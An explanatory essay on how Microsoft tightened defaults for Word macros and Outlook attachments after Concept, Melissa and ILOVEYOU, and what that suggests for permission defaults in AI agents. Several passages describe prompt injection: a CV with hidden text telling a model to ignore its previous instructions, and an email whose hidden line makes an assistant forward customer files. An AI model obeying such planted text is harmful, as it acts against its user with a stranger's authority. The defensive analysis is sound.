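# What the lockdown of Office macros and email attachments teaches about default permissions for AI agents

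## Macros, attachments, AI agents and default settings

A macro is a small program inside a document. In Microsoft Office, people usually write macros in Visual Basic for Applications (VBA), a simple programming language included with the software, for chores such as reformatting a report or adding up figures from several spreadsheets. Criminals also write macros, because opening a document can be enough to run the program inside it. From the mid-1990s, Microsoft let code in documents and email attachments run with few restrictions. It then added more in stages, and in 2022 it began to block macros in files from the internet by default. AI agents are systems in which a language model takes actions through tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. The companies that sell them now face much the same decision about what the software may do when its user has not chosen any settings.

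### How a document or an attachment runs a program

Most macros run only when someone starts them from a menu or a button, but Word runs some automatically based on their names. Microsoft's *Auto Macros*, a page of documentation for Word programmers, lists five such names. AutoOpen runs when someone opens an existing document, AutoClose when someone closes one, AutoNew when someone creates one, AutoExec when Word starts, and AutoExit when Word exits. An AutoOpen macro can be stored in the document, so it travels with it. Holding down the Shift key keeps these macros from running, but this helps only users who already suspect something.

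Companies had good reasons to want macros that run without the user asking. A macro with the same name as a menu command runs whenever the user picks that command. *At last! Office macros from the internet to be blocked by default* (Ducklin, 2022) gives the example of a firm that wants to stop staff from printing confidential documents by mistake. Virus writers used the same feature, and because VBA is easy to learn, they needed no skill in low-level programming. A running macro can do most of what the user can do, including opening and deleting files, starting other programs, and sending email through Outlook.

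An attachment is a file sent with an email. Windows uses the ending of a file's name to determine how to open it. Double-clicking a picture displays it, while double-clicking a file that ends in .exe starts a program. An attachment can be a program or a document that contains one, and the document arouses less suspicion. Ducklin, who writes for the security company Sophos, estimates that people exchanged Office documents hundreds or thousands of times more often than .exe files. Advice never to run programs from strangers therefore did little to stop people from opening spreadsheets from strangers. Some malicious attachments were worms, which send copies of themselves to other computers. Melissa, a Word macro from 1999, spread by mailing its document to people in the victim's address book.

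### How an AI agent comes to act on a stranger's text

A language model by itself only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains how a developer can let it act by giving it a list of tools. The developer describes each available operation and the inputs it takes. To use one, the model outputs a tool call, a structured request containing the tool's name and the details, such as the recipient and text of an email. Ordinary software then carries out the request and feeds the result back to the model, which may produce another tool call, and the loop continues until the model gives a final answer. Because the model never runs anything itself, the developer can always put a permission prompt, a block or a check between the request and the action.

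AI agents are vulnerable because the model receives the user's request, the developer's instructions and whatever the agent has just read as one stretch of text. In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text to a CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model follows the hidden text as a command, although the recruiter supplied the CV as material to judge.

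Databases have had a similar-looking weakness called SQL injection, in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which set in advance which part of a query is data, so the database engine never treats that part as an instruction. David C doubts that language models will ever have an equivalent fix. A model has no separate category for data and only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after an old computer security term for a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. On this view, developers can make the trick work less often and limit the damage, but they should expect it to work sometimes.

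text/plain's *AI Injection Attacks*, a blog post by Eric Lawrence of Microsoft, places prompt injection in a long line of such mix-ups. Most computers keep code and data in the same memory, and attackers learned to overflow the one into the other. Web pages mix text with scripts, and attackers learned to slip in scripts of their own. Office documents, with text and macros in one file, belong in the same family.

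Suppose a bookkeeper at a small firm gets an email with an invoice attached as a Word document, and she opens it to see what the firm owes. Word runs the document's AutoOpen macro, which copies her customer files to a server the sender controls. Windows allows this because the commands come from Word, and Word runs under her account.

Suppose the same bookkeeper has an AI assistant with access to her mailbox and files. This time the invoice is in the body of the email. The email also contains a line below the amount due, in white text on a white background, instructing any assistant that handles the message to forward the customer files to the sender. When she asks the assistant to sort the morning's invoices, the model receives the whole email, including the hidden line. It makes one tool call to fetch the files and another to send them, and the mail server accepts the message because it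 comes from her account.

In both cases she only wanted to deal with an invoice, and a stranger used content they had written to act with her authority, without stealing a password. But a macro is code, so software can check whether a document contains one, whereas the hidden line is ordinary prose and nothing marks it as different from the rest of the email. A model may also follow the line one time and ignore it the next.

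The second case is plausible. An automated attacker that OpenAI built for its security tests came up with an email whose hidden instructions told an agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*.

### Five kinds of default

A default is the setting that applies when the user hasn't chosen one. Nearly all the defaults that vendors have tried for code in documents and actions by agents fall into five kinds.

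| Default | What happens | Everyday instance |
|---|---|---|
| Run silently | The code or action goes ahead and nobody gets a question | A browser runs the scripts in a web page |
| Ask | The user sees a permission prompt and can allow the action with one click | A phone app requests the user's location |
| Block with a way round | The software refuses, but the user or an administrator can allow the action by a longer route | A browser stops at a warning page and keeps the link to continue behind a "details" button |
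| Block outright | The software refuses and the user has no way to allow the action | A work laptop does not let staff install programs |
| Automatic review | A program, usually a second AI model, allows or refuses each action in the user's place | A spam filter sorts email before its owner sees it |

Office has applied most of these default settings to macros at some point. In the 1990s macros ran silently. Later versions of Office asked first, with a warning that the user could click away. Since 2022 Office has blocked macros, with a way round, in files that carry the Mark of the Web, a label that Windows attaches to files from the internet. The one-click button is gone, but as Ducklin points out, a user can still save the file and open it in a way that lets the macros run. Asking and blocking with a way round therefore differ in how much effort it takes the user to run the macros. A company's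 administrators can also block macros in outside files outright, so that no employee can allow them, though the administrators themselves can still change the setting.

Consumer agents often ask for permission before acting. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) explains that ChatGPT's agent pauses for confirmation before sensitive steps such as completing a purchase, and urges users to check carefully what they are confirming. When Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle an agent's permission requests, in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. These answers are self-reported, so actual habits are probably worse. The usual alternative to asking the user is automatic review. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined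 five commercial agents and found that they tend to offer AI guardrails as the only way to avoid constant permission requests, and that users cannot always control those guardrails.

### How many people keep a default

Whoever sets a default decides for everyone who never changes it, so it matters how many people never do. The best-known figure comes from *Do users change their settings?* (Spool, 2011), in which the usability researcher Jared Spool recalls how, in the early days of the PC, he and his colleagues asked people to email them their Microsoft Word settings file. Several hundred did. The file held more than 150 settings, and fewer than 5% of these people had changed even one. Word came with autosave switched off at the time, so nearly all of them risked losing their work in a crash. In interviews, they said there must be a reason for the setting, because "Microsoft must know what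 they are doing." In fact, a programmer had filled the file with zeroes until someone could tell him the real defaults, and nobody ever did.

Spool's story is rather thin evidence, since he gives no exact sample, date or version of Word. He reports one exception that should worry anyone who designs agents by watching early adopters. Programmers and designers almost always changed their settings, often more than 40% of them.

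Microsoft had much better data. *Let's Talk About Customization*, a Microsoft post from June 2006, draws on usage records from about a hundred million people with Office 2003. Users had customised the toolbars or menus in fewer than 2% of sessions, and in 85% of those sessions they had changed four commands or fewer. Expert users at large companies had assured the design team that "everyone" customises. The percentages are of sessions rather than people, and they concern buttons, which carry no risk. The result is consistent with Spool's figure but doesn't confirm it.

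Page, Johnsgard and colleagues (1996) found nearly the opposite in *User Customization of a Word Processor*, a study of the rival program WordPerfect. They recruited 101 registered users without telling them that customisation was the subject, and collected their configuration files after 28 days. Ninety-two per cent had customised something, and the heaviest users had changed the most. Spool's 5% therefore cannot be a general fact about people and word processors. But the 92% includes anyone who only added a button to a toolbar, and security usually depends on one particular setting. The WordPerfect users look more passive on single settings. Only 37% had changed the interval between automatic backups from the default of ten minutes, mostly to make backups more frequent.

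Evidence on security and privacy settings is similarly mixed. *Understanding User Awareness and Behaviors Concerning Encrypted DNS Settings* (2022) tested a browser option that keeps eavesdroppers from seeing which sites a person looks up. Shown the settings pages of different browsers, between 50% (Opera) and 75.6% (Firefox) of participants kept the default. Some took it as the developers' recommendation, and others had no idea what the setting did. Interviews in *Users' Activity Logs* (2026) found the same mixture of trust and nervousness about Google's activity tracking, which is on by default; one participant did not want to "mess with the email". However, *Private Date Exposure in Facebook* (2015) found that, of the profile fields Facebook made public by default, users had restricted 39.2% to friends. Perhaps people act when they can picture who is looking, but few can picture what a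 macro setting does.

Research outside software supports a strong average effect of defaults, but the results vary too much to rely on that average. Jachimowicz, Duncan, Weber and Johnson pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants, and Columbia Business School reports that preselecting an option shifted decisions towards it by 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) stresses that the results were uneven. Many of the studies found no effect or a negative one, the positive effects ranged from 0.1 to 0.8, and the study features the analysts tested explained only 6.7% of the variance.

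Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment on search engine defaults in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*. They recruited 2,354 desktop internet users, recorded their searches through a browser extension, and analysed the 1,461 who kept the extension to the end. Nearly all used Google. The researchers asked one randomly chosen group which search engine they wanted as their default and walked them through setting it. Only 1.2% of the Google users in this group switched to Microsoft's Bing. Most of these people already had the search engine they thought they wanted, so keeping a default doesn't prove that a user has neglected the setting.

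The researchers offered another group $10 to make Bing their default for two days, with no instructions about what to do afterwards. Four in five accepted. Among those who switched, Bing still had 66% of searches after a week and 46% after two months. When asked why they had stayed with Bing, 38% said they preferred it, and 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort.

Allcott and colleagues fitted a model to these results in which a person leaves a default only if they are paying attention and the expected gain from the alternative exceeds the cost of switching. The estimated cost of switching was close to zero. People kept the default because they weren't paying attention, and an estimated 34% of users never attended to the setting at all (95% confidence interval 20% to 41%). If that carries over to security settings, making a setting easier to find will do little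 for about a third of users, who will keep the vendor's default.

In the same model, making Bing the default in every browser would raise its market share by 39 percentage points and leave consumers worse off by $73 each per year, because many would keep using a search engine they like less. A default that blocks macros likewise leaves offices that depend on them worse off.

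## 1995 to 1999: Word documents that spread viruses

Until 1995, computer viruses spread by attaching themselves to programs, and people treated documents as harmless. Word ran macros silently, which was convenient for offices that relied on them and posed no obvious risk. In the summer of 1995, a virus called Concept began to spread from one Word document to another.

### Concept

Sarah Gordon's *What a (Winword.)Concept*, published in the trade magazine Virus Bulletin in September 1995, describes how the virus's code works. When someone opens an infected document, its AutoOpen macro checks whether the computer already has the virus and stops if it does. Otherwise it copies four macros into Normal.dot, Word's default template for new documents. One is named FileSaveAs, so it runs whenever the user chooses Save As and copies the virus into the file being saved. If the user sends that file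 to a colleague who opens it in Word, the same steps run on the colleague's computer.

Concept did little damage. It displayed a box containing the digit 1 and sometimes kept people from saving their work. Its PayLoad macro never ran and contained only the comment "That's enough to prove my point", though Gordon noted that a trivial change would have made it harmful. The virus also spread slowly through existing files because, as Virus Bulletin pointed out in its October issue, it infected a document only when someone used Save As.

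Microsoft helped to spread the Concept virus. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *New Kind of Virus Riles Fanfare for Windows 95*, the company had unwittingly put an infected document on a CD-ROM it was sending to hardware manufacturers for testing Windows 95. The Independent, which described the recipients as software companies, later called this the worst case of a virus spread by CD-ROM. Advice to open files only from people you trust would not have protected those companies. Microsoft told the Monitor that fewer than 0.5% of the Word users calling its helpline reported problems with the virus, but one of its product managers called Concept "a wake-up call".

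Word ran AutoOpen macros without asking because they had a legitimate purpose, setting up the working environment that a document or its user needed. A prompt would have interrupted that work to warn of a danger that customers had not yet met. But Gordon wrote that people in her field knew someone would exploit a macro language sooner or later, and Neumann (1999) told Congress in *Computer-Communications Security Risks* that the risks had been well known for as long as Word had had macros. Besides running macros without a prompt, Word had "no concept of privilege", Gordon wrote, so a macro that arrived with somebody's letter could permanently change how Word itself worked.

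### Microsoft's first answers

Microsoft's first tool detected only Concept, but by February 1996 CIAC, the US Energy Department's computer security team, had described six macro viruses in its bulletin *Winword Macro Viruses* (1996), five for Word and one for Excel. FormatC tried to format the hard drive. Hot waited about 14 days, then erased the contents of documents as their owners opened them.

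The bulletin noted that Word ran automatic macros by default and that this was "difficult to turn off". A user could write a macro to disable them, or hold down the Shift key, but neither method stopped a virus whose macro had the same name as a menu command.

Microsoft's second tool checked documents for any macros and, if it found some, let the user open the document anyway, remove the macros first, or cancel. The tool was itself a set of macros that copied themselves into Normal.dot, "just like the virus", as CIAC noted. It protected only people who had downloaded and installed it. CIAC hoped that future versions of such programs would have a built-in warning and an easy way to disable macros, and predicted that this would make macro viruses "go away very quickly".

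Microsoft soon built a warning into Word, which until then had run macros silently. *Macro Viruses* (Muttik, 1999) reports that the warning first appeared in Word 7.0a, an updated version of the Word in Office 95, and then in Office 97, which Microsoft unveiled in January 1997. When a document contained macros, Word 97 warned that some macros "may contain viruses that could harm your computer". The user could disable the macros, enable them, or not open the document at all. The warning was on by default, and "Disable Macros" was the preselected button, so a user who just pressed Enter disabled the macros.

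The warning had several weaknesses:

- It appeared for any document with macros, and gave the user no information about what those macros would do.
- It raised false alarms. Deleting the macros from a document left traces behind, and Microsoft's *WD97*, a support article from 1998, explains that Word went on warning about them.
- Anyone could turn it off for good with one checkbox. Microsoft's list of frequently asked questions about Word macro viruses includes one from a user tired of constant prompts. The answer gives the steps for switching the warning off, while adding that Microsoft doesn't recommend it.
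- It did not cover everything. Word trusted files in the user's templates folder, as another Microsoft support article explains, and gave no warning about them. A document with no macros of its own could also link to a template that had some, and Microsoft had to issue a patch so that Word would warn about those too.

CIAC's prediction was wrong. *big macro attack* cites a count of 530 macro viruses in April 1997 and a survey that year in which they made up 80% of virus attacks on the companies questioned. By 1998 there were more than 1,000 macro viruses. Because Office 97 was new and many of those companies must still have had older versions, the survey is not a fair test of the warning, and Melissa was a better one.

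### Melissa

On Friday 26 March 1999, someone posted a Word document called LIST.DOC to an internet discussion group about sex. According to Whalley (1999), in *Melissa*, it claimed to be a list of passwords for pornographic sites. It also contained a macro. That weekend the computer emergency centre at Carnegie Mellon University, CERT (1999), published an advisory that sets out what happened on a victim's computer:

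1. The user opens the document in Word 97 or Word 2000. If macros are enabled, the virus runs immediately.
2. The virus lowers Word's macro security settings so that all macros will run in future without any warning.
3. It looks for a marker in the registry, the database where Windows and other programs keep their settings. The marker shows whether the virus has already mailed itself from this computer.
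4. If it finds no marker, it uses Outlook to send the infected document to the first 50 entries in every address book the user can read. It then writes the marker.
5. It copies itself into Normal.dot, so that new documents carry it too.
6. If the current minute matches the day of the month, it types a Scrabble joke from *The Simpsons* into the document.

The emails came from someone the recipient knew. The subject line was "Important Message From", followed by the sender's name, and the text promised "that document you asked for". If an address book entry was a mailing list, everyone on the list got a copy. Whalley thought this mattered a great deal in companies, where staff shared address books full of group addresses. Once the virus had infected other files, it could mail those out instead, including confidential ones.

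Word let macros start other programs, and Outlook let other programs read addresses and send mail, so Melissa could spread without a new flaw in Microsoft's software. Neumann described it as a result of combining features that "may seem separately desirable".

By Monday 29 March the virus had reached more than 100,000 computers, according to CERT's later list of questions and answers, which also counts more than 300 affected organisations. One site received 32,000 copies in 45 minutes. In *Melissa Macro Virus*, his testimony to Congress for the FBI, Vatis (1999) gives lower CERT figures of 81,285 machines at 233 organisations as of 12 April. The two totals conflict, and both depend on what organisations chose to report, so the true number is uncertain. The disruption is better documented. Vatis testified that the Marine Corps had halted email between its bases and that the Department of Veterans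 Affairs had taken its email offline. At Microsoft, Whalley reports, only two of five incoming mail servers were running that weekend.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, testified in *Information Security* (1999) that Melissa had reportedly done no permanent damage to systems and had not compromised sensitive government data. GAO could not quantify the lost work because the government had no process for collecting reports of it. In a letter that June, GAO still had no figures for federal agencies.

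GAO also warned that attackers can use a weakness in a widely adopted product against everyone who uses it, and cited an estimate that Office took 89% of the revenue in its market in 1997. Microsoft was therefore choosing a default for nearly every office. GAO said that organisations that had trained and alerted their staff fared much better than others, but it based this on press coverage.

The macro warning stopped some infections. Vatis said many people had it switched on, answered "no", and avoided infection. Those who caught the virus either enabled the macros or were using a copy of Word that didn't show the warning, and nobody seems to have counted how many fell into each group. CERT declined to call Melissa a worm because it could not spread without help from users.

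It could spread even if few recipients ran the macro, though. Suppose that each infected computer sends 50 emails to people who have not yet had the virus, and that 95% of them refuse to run the macro. The other 5% produce 2.5 new infections per infected computer, so the outbreak grows. To stop it, more than 98% would have to refuse. In practice, overlapping address books slow a virus down and mailing lists speed it up, but a warning that works on nearly everyone can still fail to stop an outbreak. Later research examined why so many people click through such warnings.

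### A virus that could switch off the warning

Melissa's second step was to disable Word's macro protections, so a user who allowed one macro had in effect allowed all later ones. According to Whalley, in Word 2000 the virus set the security level to its lowest value, at which Word runs every macro, and greyed out the menu item for changing it back. In Word 97 it turned off the macro warning and the prompt that would have alerted the user to changes in Normal.dot, and greyed out the Macro item on the Tools menu.

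Vatis worried that more damaging viruses could now enter these computers undetected. Users might not notice the change, since a document that opens without a warning looks like one without macros. Microsoft's *Word macro virus alert* told customers that Word 97 would protect them as long as the warning was on, which was the default setting. It also told anyone infected to check that setting, because the virus turned it off.

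Gordon had described the underlying fault four years earlier. A macro ran with the user's authority, so it could change the security setting just as the user could. Moving the setting would not have been enough on most people's computers. CERT called making Normal.dot read-only a stopgap at best, because viruses on Windows 95 and 98 could get round it. Neumann blamed the lack of any "compartmentalization" in the most widely used operating system, meaning that nothing kept one program away from what belonged to another. Locking the registry could even backfire. Whalley noted that the virus then couldn't write the marker showing it had already mailed itself, so it mailed itself again every time someone opened an infected document.

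A permission prompt is a lasting safeguard only if whatever it allows cannot change the prompt. This also applies to an AI agent with access to its own settings.

### The 1999 attachment update

ExploreZip, a virus that replied to messages in the victim's inbox, appeared a few months after Melissa. KC Lemson, who tested Outlook's handling of attachments at the time, recalls in a Microsoft post, *The history of attachment security in Outlook, part 1*, that these two outbreaks led the Outlook team to try to make users think twice before opening a dangerous file.

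Microsoft released the resulting Outlook update in June 1999 and revised it in July. It covered about 40 types of file, including programs ending in .exe. According to Microsoft's *Outlook E-mail Attachment Security Update*, a user who tried to open one saw a warning that it might contain a virus and had to save it to disk first, after which it would run as before. Microsoft described the extra step as "simply an extra chance to consider the safety of the attached file". Users could turn it off by editing the registry.

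The update did not apply to Word, Excel or PowerPoint files, so a document like Melissa's would still open straight from the email. For those files, Microsoft referred users to each program's macro settings, although a macro could change those settings, as Melissa's had recently done. Microsoft's article is also inconsistent about .vbs script files, listing them both among the protected types and among the types the update leaves alone. The update changed the default only for people who installed it. According to Slipstick Systems' *Attachment Security Update*, users of Outlook 97 and 98 had to download it separately, and users of Outlook 2000 got it by installing a larger package of fixes.

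Microsoft had avoided stronger measures because it feared making its software less useful. Lisa Gurry, a product manager for Office, said in Computerworld's *Microsoft Secures Outlook* (2000) that the company had worried about losing much of Outlook's appeal and functionality. In an interview Microsoft published in June 2000, Steven Sinofsky, the head of Office, called reducing functionality "an unprecedented step for us". Asked why the protections had not been there from the start, he said it is hard to prepare an update before knowing what attackers will target. That is a reasonable defence for a new kind of attack, but Microsoft had known about viruses in Word documents for almost four years by the time of Melissa.

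Lemson was able to see whether the 1999 update worked when the ILOVEYOU worm reached Microsoft in May 2000. She kept every copy that colleagues sent her, checked which version of Outlook each had come from, and found that many had come from the patched version.

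## 2000 to 2004: Outlook starts blocking attachments

ILOVEYOU, the worm whose copies Lemson collected, began spreading in Asia on Thursday 4 May 2000. It came in an email from someone the recipient knew, with an attachment named LOVE-LETTER-FOR-YOU.TXT.VBS. The name looks like a text file's, but Windows identifies a file's type by its last extension, and .vbs marks a script, a small program in a language closely related to VBA. The worm needed no Office document, so Word's macro warning never appeared.

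Some of Lemson's colleagues may never have seen the extra step that the 1999 update was supposed to add. According to *Outlook Tips and Techniques*, by the Outlook specialist Sue Mosher (2000), Service Release 1 of Office 2000 added .vbs to the default list of files that users had to save before opening. Microsoft had published that release only about two months before the outbreak.

### What ILOVEYOU did

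Two weeks later, Jack Brock of the GAO told a Senate subcommittee that the worm mailed itself through Outlook to every entry in all of the victim's address books (Brock, 2000, *Critical Infrastructure Protection*). He said it also searched for picture, video and music files to overwrite or replace, and tried to install a password-stealing program. CERT/CC (2000), the Carnegie Mellon centre that had tracked Melissa, warned that victims might never recover the overwritten files. Each of these files now contained the worm, and opening one ran it again. If the files were on a shared network drive, the worm could reach people who had never received the email.

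By 8 May CERT/CC had reports of more than 500,000 affected systems at over 650 sites. According to Brock, ILOVEYOU multiplied much faster than Melissa because it arrived during the working week and, unlike Melissa, did not stop at the first 50 addresses. Many agencies set their mail filters to reject the subject line "ILOVEYOU". Variants with subjects such as "Joke" got past those filters, which also blocked some of the warnings about the worm because they mentioned it by name.

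Of the 20 federal agencies GAO contacted, only seven had escaped widespread infection, largely because they used email software other than Outlook. The others mainly lost email service, most of them for a day or less, though eight agencies or parts of agencies reported longer disruptions. The Department of Health and Human Services received about three million of the messages, and some of its components had email disruptions lasting as long as six days. The Department of Labor spent over 1,600 staff hours and 1,200 contractor hours on recovery. At NASA the worm damaged at least 1,000 files, and staff could not restore all of them from backups.

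The number of messages an agency received did not reliably indicate the damage. The Veterans Health Administration received seven million, compared with 750,000 during the Melissa outbreak, yet it needed only about 240 hours to recover. Officials at Commerce, Justice and the Treasury's Bureau of Public Debt said that few of their staff had opened the attachment, which they credited to their awareness programmes, though GAO did not test that explanation.

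### What it cost

Most of the dollar figures come from three companies. Computerworld's *Love Letter Worm Rated Most Damaging Ever* (2000) reports one that Peter Tippett of the security company ICSA.net gave on the worm's first day. An analyst at Computer Economics, a Californian research firm, explained the firm's early figure in a broadcast, and the transcript is in the archive of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2000). A second FAS transcript (2000) includes a later projection by Tippett.

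Computer Economics kept revising its estimate. *Experts Brief U.S. Congress On Computer Virus* (Tully, 2000) reported a lower figure within a week, and *Microsoft Patches Outlook for Better or Worse* (ESJ, 2000) reported a much higher one in June. The Congressional Research Service's *The Economic Impact of Cyber-Attacks* (April 2004) gives Computer Economics' final figure alongside an estimate from the British firm mi2g.

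| Estimator and date | Amount | How the estimator reached it | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICSA.net, 4 May | Over $100 million by 9 a.m., over $1 billion in the end | An estimate of more than a million infected computers; lost data, interrupted work and repairs | Computerworld |
| ICSA.net, 10 May | $950 million | A projection for North American businesses only | FAS |
| Computer Economics, early May | About $10 billion in the first week | 45 million recipients, with about half of them affected | FAS |
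| Computer Economics, 10 to 11 May | $6.7 billion | Losses of companies and agencies worldwide | Tully |
| Computer Economics, June | Over $15 billion | Damage growing by $1 billion to $1.5 billion a day until the worm was gone | ESJ |
| Computer Economics, settled figure | $8.75 billion | Standard costs for clean-up, lost productivity and lost revenue, scaled up from a sample to the world | Congressional Research Service |
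| mi2g | $8.75 billion | The middle of a range from a private formula, which also counts lost reputation and falls in share prices | Congressional Research Service |

The last two rows agree exactly, but that is weak confirmation. For Sobig, a 2003 worm, the same two firms estimated $1.1 billion and $30.9 billion. The Congressional Research Service noted that both sold security services and that outsiders could not examine their models. SunWorld (2000) divided $10 billion by 45 million infected computers and got $222 each. But 45 million was the number of recipients. If only half of them were affected, the loss would be about $444 each, which is a lot for an outbreak that mostly left people without email for a day.

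Officials were more cautious. Brock cited a range from $100 million to over $10 billion and said GAO had no basis for choosing a figure. In *The "I Love You" computer virus and the financial services industry*, Malphrus (2000) told the same hearing that the Federal Reserve regarded the published numbers as "guestimates" and had found no measurable effect on the economy. The hours that individual agencies reported are better evidence than any of the totals, although nobody can add them up to a worldwide figure.

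According to Tully, GAO's Keith Rhodes told a House hearing on 10 May that neither Melissa nor ILOVEYOU had done enough damage to make people protect themselves properly. Microsoft announced a new Outlook update five days later.

### What the June 2000 update changed

The Outlook E-mail Security Update, for Outlook 98 and Outlook 2000, came out on 7 June. It mostly took away the final decision about an attachment, which the 1999 update had left to users.

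Its main part was a list of blocked file types, which Microsoft called Level 1. The list in Microsoft's support article *OL2000* has 38 entries, including programs (.exe, .com), scripts (.vbs, .js), shortcuts (.lnk, .url), screen savers (.scr) and Access databases (.mdb). A user who received one of these files could not open, save, print or delete it. Outlook showed a notice at the top of the message that it had blocked the attachment, but the file stayed in the mailbox. If the user forwarded the message, Outlook left the file out. The block also applied to mail already received, so Microsoft advised people to save any such files before installing the update.

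A second list, Level 2, was for files that users had to save to disk before opening. *Microsoft Releases "Love Bug" Fix* (Bekker, 2000) reported that the test version of May 2000 included .zip files, which hold other files in compressed form, on this list. In the finished update, the list was empty unless an administrator added file types to it. Outlook therefore treated a .zip like any other attachment, with an ordinary prompt to open or save it, and users could turn that prompt off for each file type.

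Word, Excel and PowerPoint files were on neither list, although Melissa had spread in a Word document. The update set all three programs to high macro security. According to Microsoft's *OL2000* article for developers, that setting stopped unsigned macros in Office 2000, but in Office 97 users typically got a prompt. Access had no equivalent setting, so Microsoft blocked its files altogether.

The third part was the object model guard, which applied to other programs that tried to use Outlook. If a program tried to read the address book, Outlook asked the user, who could refuse or allow access for up to ten minutes. If a program tried to send an email, Outlook asked again, with No as the default answer and the Yes button disabled for the first five seconds. On an updated computer, an ILOVEYOU script that someone had managed to run would still have had to get past both prompts before mailing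 itself.

Melissa had switched off Word's macro warning, and this time Microsoft took some care to keep programs from bypassing the prompts. Outlook stopped them from simulating the keystrokes that would dismiss a warning, and from pressing its Send button. It also showed a prompt when a program tried to save messages to disk, because the program could otherwise have searched the saved files for addresses. In Outlook 2000, programs could still bypass the prompts by sending mail through an add-on called Collaboration Data Objects. The update could not remove the add-on, so Microsoft recommended that users uninstall it by hand, and later issued a separate fix.

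Finally, the update stopped scripts and ActiveX controls, small programs that web pages can load, from running in the text of a message. Outlook had been applying the rules for ordinary websites, which let many scripts run. It now applied the rules for "restricted sites", which Microsoft tightened to block both.

### Delays and broken programs

Microsoft had planned to release the update in the week of 22 May. The test version let users add file types to the blocked list but not remove any, and customers objected. Nextgov's *Microsoft to delay security patch* (2000) reported that Microsoft would delay the release by a week to give administrators control over the list. Compatibility tests then took longer than expected, according to Nextgov's *Microsoft Outlook patch delayed again* (2000).

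Those tests mattered because other software relied on the functions that the update restricted. Word could no longer route a document from one colleague to the next by email. Palm and Windows CE handhelds had trouble synchronising their address books and inboxes with Outlook. Bekker's list of affected suppliers includes Palm, Novell and Research In Motion, the maker of the BlackBerry. More than a year later, Microsoft (2001) was still explaining how to install the update without breaking aids for disabled users. To undo the update on Outlook 2000, users had to remove and reinstall all of Office.

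Some features still worked but required permission over and over. Microsoft's *Description of known issues with the Outlook E-mail Security Update* gives the example of a mail merge, in which Word sends a personalised email to each person on a list. Each message triggered its own prompt and five-second wait, so emailing 100 people took more than eight minutes. Users also had to grant access to the address book again whenever Outlook restarted. A prompt on every message seriously hinders a worm, but it also gets office workers used to clicking Yes repeatedly.

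Mosher (2000) thought the guard was a more serious mistake than the attachment block, and complained in *The Trouble with SP2 for Microsoft Office 2000* that the guard could not distinguish "good" programs from "bad" ones. A tool that the user had chosen and installed triggered the same prompt as a worm, even if the tool's maker had digitally signed it. Permission prompts for an AI agent have a similar weakness if they show the email the agent is about to send but not whether the idea of sending it came from the user or from something the agent had read.

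GartnerGroup analysts quoted in ESJ said Microsoft had provided security by weakening Outlook as a platform for other software. A chief executive quoted there said of Outlook, "I'm not sure I want it fixed." But security specialists were pleased. In InternetNews' *Experts Applaud Microsoft's Security Moves*, the consultant Richard Smith said it was the first time in two years he had heard Microsoft say it really had to do something.

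### Workarounds

Microsoft assumed that people seldom had a good reason to email programs. Mosher, who heard from many Outlook users, was surprised by how many businesses routinely exchanged .exe and .mdb files. The .exe was often a document packaged with its own viewer, and the .mdb might be a sales report. After installing the update, these businesses had to tell their correspondents to send such files another way.

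There were plenty of other ways, and Mosher listed several in August 2000:

- The sender could put the file in a .zip, or change its ending from .exe to .ex_ and ask the recipient to change it back.
- The recipient could open the message in Outlook Web Access, the version of Outlook that ran in a browser, which blocked nothing.
- The recipient could copy the message into Outlook Express, Microsoft's free email program, which had no such block either.
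- Free add-ons could show blocked attachments or save them to disk.

Microsoft itself published some of these methods. *How to access potentially unsafe attachments in Outlook 2000* recommends using a .zip file or a link to a shared folder. It also gives step-by-step instructions for the Outlook Express route, but warns that this route might not last. Mosher reasonably asked why Microsoft considered an .exe file less dangerous in Outlook Express than in Outlook.

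The block still helped despite the workarounds. ILOVEYOU had depended on people double-clicking on impulse, and few of them would have moved the message into another email program to open the attachment. Mosher called the block annoying but "moderately useful" for careless users. The .zip workaround undermined the block more, because the sender, who could be an attacker, did the extra work.

### What administrators could change and users could not

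Sinofsky confirmed in his interview with Microsoft (2000) that end users could not customise the update. Administrators could do so only if their organisation used Exchange, Microsoft's mail server, and kept its users' mail there. They could unblock file types, block additional ones and move types to the save-first list. They could also choose whether Outlook would allow, refuse or ask the user about each kind of request from other programs, such as reading the address book or sending mail. Home users therefore officially had no way to unblock these attachments, while employees in such organisations had to go through their IT department.

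According to Microsoft's *Administrator information about the Outlook E-mail Security update*, the administrator stored the settings in a folder on the server that other users could read but not change. When Outlook started, it checked the computer's registry for an entry pointing to that folder. Without that entry, Outlook applied every restriction, and according to Mosher it did the same if it could not reach the folder. A virus that tampered with the registry therefore could not switch the protection off, and could at most make Outlook use settings that an administrator had already approved.

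Administrators had to type users' names into the system one by one because it ignored mailing lists, and Microsoft warned that it was not designed for large numbers of people. Mosher advised companies to put off installing the update until they had listed every program that worked with Outlook and every person who used it, much as they had just done for the year 2000 bug.

Microsoft later let users unblock chosen file types. Slipstick Systems explains that users could do this in Outlook 2002, and in Outlook 2000 after Service Pack 3, by adding an entry to the registry. They then had to save files of those types before opening them, which amounted to the protection of 1999. Daily (2003) wrote in *Relaxing Outlook 2002 Attachment Security* that the blocking had led to many help-desk calls at some organisations, and recommended a free program that let users change the entry from a simple menu.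 The entry was in the user's own part of the registry, so a malicious program running under the user's account could in principle change it too.

### From optional download to default

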